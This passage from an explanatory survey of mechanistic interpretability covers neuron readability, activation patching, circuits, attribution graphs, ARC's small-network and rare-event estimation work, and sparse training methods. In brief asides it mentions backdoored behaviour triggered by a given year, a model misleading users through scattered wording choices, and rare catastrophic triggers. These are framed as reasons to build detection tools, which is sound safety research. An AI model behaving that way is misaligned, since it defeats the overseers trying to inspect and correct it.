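Sharing neurons between facts could also help explain how a model knows more facts than it has neurons. For example, 1,000 neurons can form about 166 million different groups of three. Each neuron could keep an understandable meaning, such as "Texas" or "capital city", while helping to represent many facts, although facts that share neurons might interfere with each other.

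In *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, Linsefors (2026) expects something like superposition in the residual stream, which is narrower than the MLP layers and needs much more compression, but not in the neurons. She argues that overlapping features everywhere would create too much interference, and that the work of correcting the errors would probably outweigh the benefit. She also notes that a Goodfire method for breaking a model's MLP parameters into components found fewer active components than there were neurons. If she is right, researchers could read the neurons directly but would still need other tools for the vectors passed between layers.

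### How many neurons each token needs

A model would be easier to study if only a few neurons mattered at a time. To test whether this is the case, Tigges and colleagues kept the strongest 320 of the 4,096 neurons in the chosen experts for each token in each layer, and set the other 92.2% to zero. The model's loss rose by 2.9%. If the average loss had been 2, this increase would reduce the probability of the correct token to about 94% of its original value at a typical position.

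A small rise in average loss does not show that the weak activations are unimportant for rare behaviour, because the average can rise only slightly even when the model fails badly on a few tokens. If the loss on one token in every 1,000 jumped from 1 to 20, an average loss of 2 would rise by only 0.019, or less than 1%.

*LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, by the pseudonymous inneratom-ai (2026), extended the measurement to 23 open models with between 270 million and 35 billion parameters. Seventeen were dense, meaning they use all their neurons on every token, and six were mixtures of experts. The study measured how many neurons each model had to keep for its loss to rise by no more than 2.9%.

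In all four families of dense models, larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons. In Gemma 3, the share fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest. But the largest has 36 times as many neurons, so it needed about 20 times as many per token.

| Family | Range of sizes (parameters) | Neurons needed per token | Increase |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5-fold |
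| Qwen3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1-fold |
| OLMo | 1 to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3-fold |
| Granite | 2 to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4-fold |

A person who spent one second on each of 286,000 neurons would need more than three days for a single token. AI agents can work much faster, but the amount of material still grows with the size of the model. That amount is not evidence for or against the readability of individual neurons. inneratom-ai plans a separate study of Cammarata's 90% estimate.

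Arora and colleagues needed 200 neurons rather than 286,000 largely because they asked a narrower question. Their 200 neurons account for a model's preference for one form of a verb over another, with the rest of the model held at its average. It takes 286,000 to keep the whole prediction nearly intact when the other neurons are set to zero. Someone investigating a specific behaviour may therefore have far fewer neurons to examine than someone who wants to know everything the model is doing.

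The pseudonymous study also found that the figure for Goodfire's model depends on whether it includes neurons in the shared expert, a block that processes every token. Tigges and colleagues did not remove any neurons from this block. When its neurons are counted, the model keeps about 18% of its active neurons under Goodfire's rule, compared with 7.8% when they are not. If all the neurons are ranked together, the model needs 12%.

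Routing can make neurons look more specialised than they are. If a router sent only French text to one expert, a neuron in that expert that responded to any noun would look like a detector of French nouns. In two mixture-of-experts models, inneratom-ai sorted the tokens with a standard clustering method instead of the router, and neurons looked almost as selective. Much of the apparent selectivity in those models therefore came from sorting the tokens. This may not apply to the model Goodfire studied, where the choice of expert depends much less on which token is being processed.

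### From readable neurons to an understood network

Cammarata's essay attracted attention well beyond the field. *Explosive Document Claims That AI Is Not What We Think* (Landymore, 2026) reported that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, praised it and that an OpenAI researcher called it a "major moment in scientific history". OpenAI had also held talks with Goodfire about an acquisition or partnership, according to The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman's Eye*.

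Several interpretability researchers were less impressed. Chris Potts of Stanford University considers the essay little more than a hunch and thinks it makes the underlying problems no easier, according to *Media Monitor*. Potts had earlier responded to people who dismiss the field, in *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* (2025), so he is not a general sceptic. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind called the work interesting but not a significant update to the big picture, and IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean'* (2026) reported his view that it stretches the word "readable" too far. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that researchers currently understand less than 0.01% of the best models' inner workings.

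It was fair to call an estimate from preliminary audits a "hunch". The word fits the November results less well, because they include interventions and predictions that could have failed. The objection that the underlying problems are no easier is harder to answer. Studying neurons directly may spare researchers the work of training a second network, along with that network's errors, but they still have to find out how the neurons work together.

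Accurate descriptions of neurons for Dallas, Texas, and Austin, for example, would not show whether a model uses Texas to get from Dallas to Austin or only activates the Texas neuron as a by-product. Cammarata told MIT Technology Review that his findings are not a full solution and that it is still unclear how much combinations of neurons matter.

Neurons are also only part of a transformer, and describing them does not explain what the attention heads do. RelP holds the attention weights fixed, so it can help identify the neurons that matter once a head has attended to "secretaries", but it does not show why the head attended to that word rather than "cars".

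The unexplained poles could also matter. A model with two million neurons has four million poles, so leaving 3% unexplained would leave 120,000. A hidden behaviour, such as writing vulnerable code when the prompt gives a certain year, might depend on only a few of those.

So far the descriptions have done well mostly on ordinary text. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, the pseudonymous testingthewaters (2026) argues that the choice of texts is crucial because people most want interpretability when a model behaves unexpectedly. testingthewaters proposes tests on patterns that a model must learn from the prompt itself, on gibberish, on jailbreaks, and on "glitch tokens", rare tokens that cause erratic behaviour. The post also proposes judging an explanation by whether it predicts the model's behaviour better than reading the prompt does. Knowing that a neuron responds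 to Colorado adds little when the prompt is about Denver. It would add much more if the neuron became active during a jailbreak made of nonsense words, provided that the description still held there.

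## Tracing how a network computes its answer

A lens can show "spider" in a model's middle layers and "8" near the end, but not how the model gets from one to the other. To explain that step, researchers have to find the components that carry it out and show that the answer depends on those components in the way they claim. A set of connected components that together carry out an identifiable computation is called a circuit.

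### Activation patching step by step

GPT-2 small, a language model from 2019, completes the sentence "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". It has 12 layers with 12 attention heads each. A researcher can use activation patching to find out which heads matter for this answer:

1. Write a second prompt that differs only in the respect under study. Here it could end "Mary gave a drink to", which makes "John" the right answer.
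2. Run the model on the first prompt and save the output of every head at every token position.
3. Run the model on the second prompt, but replace one head's output at one position with the saved output. All later layers then work from the altered residual stream.
4. Measure how far the answer has moved from "John" towards "Mary".
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 for every other head and position.

If $m$ is the model's score for "Mary" minus its score for "John", the effect of a patch is

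$$\text{effect} = \frac{m_{\text{patched}} - m_{\text{second}}}{m_{\text{first}} - m_{\text{second}}}$$

Suppose $m$ is 3 on the first prompt and −3 on the second, and patching one head raises it from −3 to −1.5. The effect is 0.25, so this head's output carries enough information to move the answer a quarter of the way.

The choice of the second prompt determines which heads patching can identify. Both prompts here need a name at the end, so patching picks out the heads that carry information about which name occurs twice, not the heads that make the model predict a name. If the second prompt were about the weather, almost every head would seem to matter.

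The direction of the patch matters too. Suppose either of two heads can supply the answer alone. Copying one head's output into the second run changes the answer, but spoiling one head in the first run does nothing, because the other still works. If both heads are necessary, copying one does nothing, but spoiling one changes the answer. Researchers who patch in only one direction can therefore miss important components.

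Each patch needs its own run of the model. GPT-2 small has 144 heads and this prompt has 14 tokens, so patching every head at every token takes about 2,000 runs. That is easy, but searching every neuron in a large model is much harder, so methods such as RelP estimate the effects from rates of change. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (Sawant and Krejčí, 2026) describes TransformerLens as a key practical tool for such experiments. This open-source library lets researchers save, remove or replace activations during a run.

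### Early circuits in language models

In 2022, Wang and colleagues used a form of patching to find the indirect-object circuit, a set of 26 attention heads that completes the Mary and John sentence. Some detect that "John" occurs twice, others pass this information to the end of the sentence and turn attention away from "John", and a third group attends to the remaining name and copies it. When the researchers disabled the copying heads, other heads that had contributed little did much of the copying instead.

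Induction heads, which researchers at Anthropic described in 2021 and 2022, continue a pattern from earlier in the text. In an example from Sawant and Krejčí, a text mentions "Aunt Sally" and later reaches "Aunt" again. When the model processed "Sally", a head in an early layer added to the stream at that position the information that the previous token was "Aunt". At the second "Aunt", the induction head's query matches this information, so the head attends to "Sally" and copies it to the output. The mechanism works for names the model has never seen, and many researchers think it is part of how models learn from their prompts.

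These accounts describe in words what each head does but don't give a formula for what the whole network computes, so nobody can replace the network's parts with the explanation and check that the network still works. Researchers have done this for a much smaller network.

### A network that adds by rotation

In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer transformer to add two numbers modulo 113, which means keeping the remainder after dividing the sum by 113. For example, 100 + 30 gives 17. The network had four attention heads and 512 neurons. The researchers trained it on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs and tested it on the rest.

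Addition modulo 113 works like a clock with 113 hours, where a sum that goes past the top starts again from zero. The network represents each number as an angle and adds numbers by adding angles. It uses several clocks at once, which run at different speeds. On the clock with frequency $k$, increasing a number by 1 turns the hand by the angle

$$w_k = \frac{2\pi k}{113}$$

so the hand goes round exactly $k$ times as the number rises by 113. The trained network used five frequencies: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52.

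For inputs $a$ and $b$, let $\alpha = w_k a$ and $\beta = w_k b$ be their angles on one of the clocks. The embedding first looks up the sines and cosines of both angles. The attention heads and neurons then multiply them to get the cosine and sine of the combined angle:

$$\cos(\alpha+\beta) = \cos\alpha\,\cos\beta - \sin\alpha\,\sin\beta$$

$$\sin(\alpha+\beta) = \sin\alpha\,\cos\beta + \cos\alpha\,\sin\beta$$

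Finally, the output weights compare this angle with the angle $\gamma = w_k c$ of every possible answer $c$:

$$\cos(\alpha+\beta-\gamma) = \cos(\alpha+\beta)\,\cos\gamma + \sin(\alpha+\beta)\,\sin\gamma$$

The last step needs only addition and multiplication by constants, because $\cos\gamma$ and $\sin\gamma$ are the same for every input and the network can store them in its weights. The cosine reaches its maximum of 1 when $a+b-c$ is a multiple of 113, which is exactly when $c$ is the right answer.

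One clock would not be reliable. For 100 + 30, the right answer, 17, scores 1 at frequency 14, but the wrong answer 25 scores 0.998, because it is eight steps from 17 and eight steps bring this clock's hand almost back to where it started. The network adds up the scores from all five frequencies. If they had equal weight, 17 would score 5 and 25 only about 1.4, because the other four frequencies together would add only about 0.4 to 25's score.

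### How the researchers tested the explanation

Nanda and colleagues first noticed regular waves in the network's weights and activations, which suggested but did not prove that the network used sines and cosines. They then checked each step. The output weights matched the sines and cosines of the five frequencies with an error under 0.55% of the weights' overall size. The predicted sines and cosines of the combined angle explained 93–98% of the variance in the neurons' activations along the directions that these weights read.

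The most convincing tests replaced parts of the network with the explanation. For 433 of the 512 neurons, a simple formula in the sines and cosines of one frequency explained over 85% of the variance. When the researchers substituted the formulas for these neurons' real activations, the loss rose by only 3% and the accuracy did not change. Deleting everything from the neurons' activations except the ten directions for the five frequencies halved the loss. Deleting only those ten directions raised the loss to 5.27, worse than the 4.73 a network would get by giving all 113 answers the same probability.

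An explanation can perform better than the network it explains, probably because it omits small leftover parts of the network that make the answers slightly worse. The explanation therefore describes the algorithm well but doesn't describe the network quite perfectly.

The explanation also helped Nanda and colleagues study grokking, a network's delayed success on data it was not trained on. Their network soon got all the training pairs right but failed on other pairs until about 10,000 passes through the data, when its accuracy on them rose sharply. By removing the five frequencies from the outputs at each stage of training, the researchers found that the network had started to rely on these frequencies after about 1,400 passes. The sudden improvement came later, as weight decay, which constantly shrinks the weights during training, removed the memorised answers. However, the researchers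 had to know which frequencies the finished network used, and their measures could not predict when the jump would come.

This is about as close to a transparent network as researchers have come, but the case is unusually favourable. The task has an exact mathematical solution, the network does nothing else, and researchers can test every input. Even so, the analysis took a lot of manual work. IAIFI, an American institute for AI and physics, describes research in which similar networks learned different algorithms for the same addition task, so the analysis does not automatically apply to other networks.

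### Attribution graphs

Researchers rarely know what formula to look for in a language model. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) presents a method for diagramming the steps behind one output token on one prompt. The Dallas example comes from this method.

Researchers start with a replacement model, in which the features of a cross-layer transcoder replace the MLP neurons. This model is not accurate enough to study alone. For an 18-layer test model, its top answer matched the original's on only half of the test prompts, which excluded those where the original was very confident. The researchers therefore build a local replacement model for each prompt. They add back the exact difference between each MLP's real output and the transcoder's version of it, and they freeze the attention weights and normalisation factors at their values for that prompt. These corrections force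 the outputs to match exactly, so the match is no evidence that the two models work in the same way.

The graph has four kinds of node: the tokens of the prompt, the active features, the corrections (called error nodes) and the possible output tokens. An edge from a source $s$ to a target $t$ shows how much $s$ directly contributes to $t$:

$$A_{s \to t} = a_s\, w_{s \to t}, \qquad h_t = \sum_s A_{s \to t}$$

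Here $a_s$ is the activation of the source, $w_{s \to t}$ is the strength of its connection to the target, and $h_t$ is the target's total input. The target becomes active if $h_t$ exceeds a threshold. The freezing allows the contributions to add up this simply.

Suppose a "say Austin" feature gets input from three others on the Dallas prompt. A "Texas" feature has an activation of 4 and a connection of 0.5, a "say a capital" feature has 3 and 0.4, and a "Dallas" feature has 5 and 0.1. Multiplying each activation by its connection gives edges of 2, 1.2 and 0.5, for a total of 3.7. According to the graph, flipping the "Texas" activation to −4 would lower the total to −0.3, which should switch the "say Austin" feature off.

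Real graphs are far bigger, and even a short prompt can produce millions of edges. A pruning program keeps the nodes and edges that most influence the output, directly or through other nodes. This typically cuts the number of nodes tenfold and the behaviour explained by 20%. Hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of edges often remain. A researcher then groups features that play the same role, such as those related to Texas. The final diagram for the Dallas prompt has one path from "Dallas" through "Texas" to "say Austin", another from "capital" through "say a capital" to "say Austin", and the shortcut from "Dallas" straight to "say Austin".

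The grouping depends on human judgement, and no automatic method that Ameisen and colleagues tried could replace it. A neat diagram could therefore partly reflect what the researcher expected to see, so Ameisen and colleagues treat a graph as a hypothesis and test it by changing features in the original model. The experiments with Dallas, Texas and California features were such tests.

Tests on the sum 36 + 59 gave mixed results. When the researchers suppressed the features for a number ending in 6, the model answered 98 instead of 95. It kept the right tens digit and gave the last digit of 9 + 9, which fits the graph's separate paths for size and last digit. By the same logic, suppressing the features for a number ending in 9 should have produced 92, but the model answered 91. The graph correctly identified which features affected the last digit, but it was not precise enough to predict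 what that digit would become.

Lindsey and colleagues estimate that attribution graphs gave them satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they describe their published examples as success cases. The estimate is rough and depends on what they found satisfying, but it means that even the method's developers couldn't use it to get a good account of most prompts.

### What the graphs leave out

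Error nodes have outgoing edges but no incoming ones. If a model computed "Texas" partly in a way that the transcoder failed to reproduce, the graph would show an error node contributing to "Austin", with nothing leading into it. A hidden step could therefore be missing from the graph even though the graph's total adds up exactly.

A larger gap is that the graphs don't explain where attention heads attend. A graph can show that information about Dallas moved to the end of the prompt, but not why the heads attended to "Dallas". In an example from Ameisen and colleagues, the model completes "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" with "DAG". The graph shows clear paths from "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group" but almost nothing from "National", which they suspect mainly influences where the heads attend. The omission would be worse for an induction head, because the graph would leave out how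 the head finds the right token to copy. The validation experiments can't reveal these omissions, since they also hold attention fixed.

Tracing is also difficult because a model's behaviour usually extends over many tokens. An answer of 1,000 tokens would need 1,000 graphs, each with hundreds of nodes after pruning. Somebody would then have to work out how the steps behind one token affected later tokens through the text. A decision to mislead a user might appear as many small choices of wording, none of which looks suspicious in its own graph.

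Each graph also covers only one prompt. Ameisen and colleagues tried to describe the connections between features across all prompts, but ran into interference. Millions of features share the residual stream, so two that are never active together can still have a strong connection in the weights, even though it has no effect. Many of the strongest connections of a feature for naming games made no obvious sense. Favoring connections between features that are often active together produced more sensible results, but these depended heavily on the statistics of the texts and less on the weights.

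### Splitting the weights instead of the activations

The weights are the same for every prompt, so a description of the weights could in principle cover all prompts at once. Parameter decomposition is meant to split the weights into components that each do one job. Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues introduced the approach in early 2025, and Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey published a more practical version, stochastic parameter decomposition, later that year.

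In the later version, each component reads one direction and writes one direction. A weight matrix $W$ is the sum of its components:

$$W = \sum_c u_c v_c^{\top}$$

For example,

$$\begin{pmatrix} 2 & 1 \\ 1 & 2 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 1.5 & 1.5 \\ 1.5 & 1.5 \end{pmatrix} + \begin{pmatrix} 0.5 & -0.5 \\ -0.5 & 0.5 \end{pmatrix}$$

The first component triples the input (1, 1) and maps (1, −1) to zero, while the second leaves (1, −1) unchanged and maps (1, 1) to zero. If a network only received inputs along these two directions, the matrix would be performing two separate operations, but nobody could tell this by looking at its four entries one at a time.

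There are endless ways to split a matrix, so the method looks for one in which each input needs as few components as possible. A small additional network estimates the importance $g_c(x)$ of each component for an input $x$, from 0 to 1. Training then multiplies each component by a random number

$$m_c = g_c(x) + (1 - g_c(x))\, r_c$$

where $r_c$ is anywhere between 0 and 1, and it penalises any change in the original network's output. A component with importance 1 always stays at full strength. A component with importance 0 might stay, disappear or shrink by any amount, and the output should remain the same in each case. This makes it harder for the method to label a component as unimportant when the network still depends on it.

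Parameter decomposition has some advantages over attribution graphs. Training pushes the components to add up to the real weights, and researchers can apply the method to attention matrices as well as MLPs. The 2025 experiments recovered the known mechanisms of small artificial networks, which is encouraging, but language models are much harder to explain. People still have to work out what each component does and how components interact. The importance estimates also come from a limited set of inputs, so a component that matters only for a rare trigger could look unimportant.

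### AlgZoo: unexplained networks with a few hundred parameters

Most of these methods aim at a partial understanding of large models. In January 2026, Hilton argued in *AlgZoo* that researchers had paid too little attention to fully understanding slightly complex models. AlgZoo is a collection of networks from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), with 8 to 1,408 parameters each, all trained on simple tasks.

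ARC has spent the most time on networks that find the position of the second-largest number in a sequence. They are recurrent networks, which read one number $x_t$ at a time and update a small set of neurons $h_t$:

$$h_{t+1} = \mathrm{ReLU}(W^{hh} h_t + W^{hi} x_t)$$

After the last number, another matrix turns the neurons into a score for each position.

| Parameters | Neurons | Numbers in the sequence | Accuracy | ARC's understanding |
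| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 2 | 2 | 99.99% | Full |
| 32 | 4 | 3 | 98.5% | More or less full |
| 432 | 16 | 10 | 95.3% | Partial |

The smallest network in ARC's *AlgZoo* has to pick the second-largest of two numbers, which is the smaller one. The paper includes a perfect hand-made version of this network, which shows what a full explanation looks like. After the network reads $x_0$ and $x_1$, one neuron holds $x_1 - x_0$ and the other holds $x_0 - x_1$, with negative values replaced by zero. For the numbers 3 and 1, the neurons end at 0 and 2. The second neuron is active, so the network picks the second number. The trained network does nearly the same thing. ARC calculated from its weights that it should make a mistake about once in 13,000 sequences, which is very close to the measured rate.

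The 432-parameter network is much harder to understand. ARC found that one neuron approximately stores the largest number up to the previous step, or zero if all were negative. Another stores how much the latest number raises that maximum. After the sequence 1, 4, 2, 6, these neurons would hold about 4 and 2. Three more neurons help calculate what the maximum would be without one of the numbers. This is a sensible way to find the second-largest number, since it becomes the maximum when the largest is left out.

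ARC then built a network by hand that uses this idea throughout and reaches 99% accuracy. But it has 22 neurons, and ARC could not match most of the trained network's 16 neurons to them. Eleven of those 16 have many strong connections and are hard to describe simply. The hand-made network shows that the algorithm works, but not that the trained network uses it. Readers of the post have since described the roles of more neurons, partly by running the network and looking for patterns in its activations. ARC wants them to derive such patterns from the weights.

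ARC regards fully understanding these networks as practically a prerequisite for fully understanding language models, which can easily do the same tasks. That seems right, but partial understanding of a language model could still be useful, and some parts of a large model may be easier to explain than this small network, whose few neurons each have to do a lot. With only 432 parameters, though, the network is too small for size alone to explain why it hasn't been fully understood.

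### Predicting behaviour without sampling

ARC's standard for an explanation is stricter than most. An explanation must make it possible to estimate how well the network performs from its structure, without running it on examples. Testing the 432-parameter network on 10,000 random sequences would usually give its accuracy to within about 0.2 percentage points. ARC challenges researchers to estimate the accuracy from the weights at least as accurately, using the same amount of computation.

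ARC also has a more demanding test for full understanding, which it calls surprise accounting. The test counts, in bits, the facts about the weights that an explanation has to check and that could have turned out otherwise. A yes-or-no fact counts as one bit. The explanation of the 10-parameter network uses about 40 bits: 14 for the signs and sizes of the weights, 4 for comparing pairs of coefficients and 22 for finding that two further pairs are almost equal. ARC considers this low enough because training probably had to select the network about as precisely. Checking a deep network case by case would take more bits than the weights contain, so a long list of correct observations would not count as understanding.

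The purpose of ARC's standard is to predict rare events, since sampling is already an easy way to measure ordinary accuracy. ARC's *Competing with sampling* gives the example of a model that causes a catastrophe only if three independent conditions all hold, each with a probability of one in a million. The probability of a catastrophe is then $10^{-18}$, and random tests would need about $10^{18}$ runs to find one. Somebody who knew the structure could measure each condition separately, with about three million runs in all, and multiply the results.

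ARC does not expect people to be able to understand such explanations. An explanation could be as long and incomprehensible as the network itself, provided an algorithm can use it to make good estimates. Such a system would pass the test of prediction, but not necessarily the test of explaining the network to people. It would help estimate how likely a model is to do something terrible, but would be less useful for finding out why.

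ARC's clearest success so far is with networks that have learned nothing. Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, estimated the average output of MLPs with random weights without running them on any input. A single neuron shows the basic idea. Suppose it has two independent inputs, each following a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, and the weights 3 and 4. The weighted sum has variance $3^2 + 4^2 = 25$, so its standard deviation is 5. After a ReLU, the average output is

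$$\frac{5}{\sqrt{2\pi}} \approx 2.0$$

which takes one calculation instead of thousands of samples.

In later layers, the activations no longer follow a normal distribution exactly. The method tracks their means and covariances from layer to layer and, for greater precision, further statistics called cumulants, which measure departures from a normal distribution. For networks with four hidden layers of 256 neurons, it was more accurate than sampling over a wide range of amounts of computation, and in some cases needed less than a hundredth as much. ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* reports that the advantage was even greater for rare events. ARC has started a public contest to improve on these algorithms.

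The method works because random weights keep the departures from a normal distribution small and predictable. Training can make a few departures very important, and the algorithm would have to know which ones to track. ARC hopes to find them by watching how structure develops during training, but it has no general way to do this yet. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (2026), an overview by one of ARC's researchers, says that the team does not fully understand a single non-trivial problem of this type. It says that "continued failure will be a huge red flag" and that solving some simple examples would be a big step forward.

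## Training networks to be easier to understand

The training of ARC's 432-parameter network did not favour a solution that people could understand. Developers could try to choose architectures and training procedures that lead to simpler mechanisms. Cammarata's retrained image classifier suggests that ordinary design improvements can have this effect by accident. Other researchers have tried to make mechanisms simpler, mostly by limiting how many neurons or connections a network can use.

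### SoLU: making neurons compete

In an ordinary MLP, the function $g$ acts on each neuron separately, so a network can easily spread one feature over several neurons. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Softmax Linear Units*, replaced it with a function that makes the neurons in a layer compete. If $x$ is the list of the neurons' inputs, the softmax linear unit (SoLU) multiplies each input by its softmax value:

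$$\mathrm{SoLU}(x) = x \odot \mathrm{softmax}(x)$$

With four neurons and the inputs 4, 0, 0 and 0, the first neuron's output is about 3.8. With the inputs 1, 1, 1 and 1, each output is only 0.25. A feature concentrated in one neuron keeps almost all of its strength, while a feature spread evenly over four loses three quarters of it.

The neurons seemed much easier to interpret, but the models predicted text only as well as ordinary models 30–50% smaller. After the researchers added a LayerNorm, a step that rescales a layer's activations to a standard size, models with up to 50 billion parameters performed about as well as ordinary ones of the same size.

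To measure the benefit, three of the researchers spent a minute or two on each of several hundred neurons, without knowing which model each came from. They counted a neuron as interpretable if a single idea explained at least 80% of its strongest activations. In models with up to 40 layers, the share of interpretable neurons rose from about 35% to 60%. In the largest model, with 64 layers, it rose only from 33% to 42%.

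LayerNorm also undoes part of the competition. When all of a layer's activations are small, it enlarges them, so a feature that SoLU has weakened can still affect the output. One of the researchers sorted about a thousand examples for a neuron that seemed to respond to "left" and "right". After LayerNorm, the neuron's weak activations were much more likely to be unrelated to those words. The check was informal, but its result fits the team's suspicion that SoLU had pushed other features into weak activations, where they are harder to study than in an ordinary model. Elhage and colleagues also later lost confidence in their one-minute test, because it covers only strong activations.

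These results are weak evidence that the problem has an insoluble core, though the essay *interpretability isn't free* takes them as a hint of one. The models may have recovered because LayerNorm let them overlap features again, or because it made training easier, which was the researchers' original reason for adding it.

### Setting most of the weights to zero

SoLU leaves every neuron connected to thousands of others. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI removed most of the connections between neurons. OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025) describes the aim as a network with many more neurons, each with only a few dozen connections.

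The researchers trained transformers on Python code. After every training step, the program kept the weights with the largest absolute values in each matrix and set the rest to zero. For example, a matrix limited to two nonzero weights would change from 0.9, −0.05, 0.2 and −1.1 to 0.9, 0, 0 and −1.1. A zeroed weight could become nonzero again if a later update made it large enough. The program tightened the limit gradually, usually over the first half of training, until only about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero in the sparsest models. It also kept only the strongest quarter of the activations in most places in the network.

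Spreading a concept over many neurons would use up many of the network's few connections. Zeroing weights also avoids the meaningless connections that hindered researchers' attempts to extend attribution graphs to all prompts. In *the difference between activation sparsity, circuit sparsity, and weight sparsity*, Leo Gao explains that SAE-style sparsity only makes features rarely active, whereas zeroing weights guarantees that most connections do not exist.

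To measure the effect, the team wrote 20 tasks in which a model chooses between two ways of continuing a piece of code. For each task, they searched for the smallest part of the model that could achieve a loss of 0.15, which corresponds to giving the right answer a probability of about 86%. This search, called pruning, freezes everything outside the chosen part at its average activation. The part that remains is the circuit, and its size is the number of nonzero weights connecting its components.

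Circuits were about 16 times smaller in a sparse model than in an ordinary model that predicted code about equally well. When the researchers disabled only a circuit, performance on its task collapsed.

### How the sparse models close quotes and brackets

A Python string that opens with a double quote must close with one. The sparse model's circuit for choosing the closing quote has just nine connections. One neuron in the first layer is positive at an opening quote of either kind, and a second is positive at a double quote and negative at a single one. In a later layer, an attention head uses the first neuron's signal as its key and the second's as its value. The head's query doesn't depend on the text, so at the end of the string the head attends to the opening quote and copies the second neuron's signal from there. The sign of that signal determines which closing quote the model predicts.

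Another circuit predicts whether a list closes with one bracket or two. An attention head detects opening brackets and averages this signal over all the tokens so far. A later head predicts two closing brackets if the average is high enough.

This mechanism should fail on long lists. Two opening brackets among 20 tokens give an average of 0.1, but among 200 tokens only 0.01, so the model should mistake a long nested list for a flat one. Gao and colleagues found that the complete model did make this mistake, as did ordinary models of similar ability. They also made the sparse model close a flat list with two brackets by putting a comment with unmatched brackets before it. A transparent system should let researchers predict failures on new kinds of input, and few explanations of language models have passed such a test.

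The researchers chose three circuits that looked simple and worked them out by hand, taking about a day for each. The third, which tracks whether a variable holds a set or a string, was only partly interpretable.

### Whether the small circuits are real

In *weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, Drori (2026) trained similar models on simple stories and mostly reproduced the finding of smaller circuits. Drori then used pruning to look for a circuit that there was no reason to expect in the model, one that continues a sentence about a man with "is" and a sentence about a woman with "when". Pruning found a circuit of about 30 nodes that did this with over 95% accuracy. The sensible version of the task, choosing "he" or "she", needed about 10 nodes.

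A comment on the post suggests an explanation, which is that pruning a large network may disable parts whose removal happens to push the output towards the desired answer. The resulting circuit would then do the task in a way that the intact model doesn't.

Drori also tested sentences such as "when Leo was at the store, Mia urged", where the next word should be "him". Pruning used only sentences with one male and one female name. A circuit can succeed on these by checking the first person's gender or by choosing the pronoun for the opposite gender to the second person's. The full model also did well when both people had the same gender, so it must have relied mainly on the first method. But pruning often found circuits that failed almost completely on same-gender sentences.

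Drori disabled nodes by setting them to zero instead of their average, and suspects that this made the circuits less faithful. Drori blames the pruning method and leaves open whether weight-sparse training is promising. The 16-fold difference depends on pruning, so it is less certain than it first appears. The bracket result is stronger because the predicted failures occurred in the complete model.

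In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) avoided pruning by studying one weight at a time. They set a weight to zero, recorded which predictions changed, and had a language model write a rule for when the weight matters. A rule passed if restoring the weight only where the rule applied repaired at least 75% of the damage and restoring it everywhere else repaired at most 25%.

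Rules for when a weight matters passed reliably on new text for 15% of the nonzero weights sampled from Gao and colleagues' sparse model and 9.6% of those from a sparse model of Drori's, compared with 1.5% and 0.4% for two ordinary models. This is good evidence that sparse training makes individual weights more readable. But most of the nonzero weights sampled from the sparse models still failed the test, and a rule for when a weight matters only partly explains what the weight does.

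### Sparse neurons, sparse attention and learned curves

Feature-sparse training limits how many neurons are active at once. SoLU was an early form of it. In *Sparse Transformer*, Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026) trained a five-layer model on children's stories with 8,192 neurons in each MLP layer, and let only the eight strongest act on each token. A language model then wrote short descriptions of the neurons and used them to tell passages that activated a neuron from passages that didn't. It was right 87% of the time, compared with 61% for neurons from an ordinary model with the same loss and 50% for guessing.

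In *Sparsely gated tiny linear experts*, Schug (2026) tried a related design in models with up to four billion parameters. A gating network picks a few neurons from a huge pool, and each chosen neuron multiplies its input by fixed numbers, with no nonlinear function. With the same training computation, these models predicted text about as well as standard designs or better, so sparse activity need not reduce capability. Schug looked inside only a four-layer story model, where the neurons chosen for "dog" resembled those chosen for other animals. Whether the larger models are easier to understand is an open question.

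Attention-sparse training makes each head attend to only a few tokens. *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (Barez and colleagues, 2025) reports doing this by further training an existing language model, whose performance stayed close to the original. Attribution graphs of the model then had fewer components between one feature and the next. This makes it easier to see where information comes from, but researchers still have to explain why, for example, a head attends only to "Dallas".

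Kolmogorov–Arnold networks (KANs) change the basic building blocks. An ordinary connection multiplies its input by a number. In a KAN, each connection applies its own learned curve $\psi_i$, and the node adds up the results:

$$y = \sum_i \psi_i(v_i)$$

Researchers can plot each curve and often find a formula for it. For example, a KAN could multiply $a$ and $b$ by computing $a+b$ and $a-b$, squaring each, dividing both squares by four and subtracting the second result from the first. For 3 and 2, this gives 25/4 − 1/4 = 6. Every curve in this network is simple, but someone still has to notice that together they perform multiplication. Barez and colleagues report that KANs have helped rediscover known physical equations, but that they take more compute to train than MLPs and remain unproven at the scale of large language models.

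### The price of legibility

Gao and colleagues plot each model's prediction loss against the size of its circuits. Among models with the same total number of weights, setting more weights to zero makes the circuits smaller but the predictions worse. A larger model with the same number of nonzero weights has smaller circuits and predicts better, because more possible connections are available during training. The team has not yet managed to keep models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights.

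For limits on active neurons, Korznikov and colleagues fitted a formula to 35 small models:

$$\text{loss} \approx 1.696\, M^{-0.038} K^{-0.015}$$

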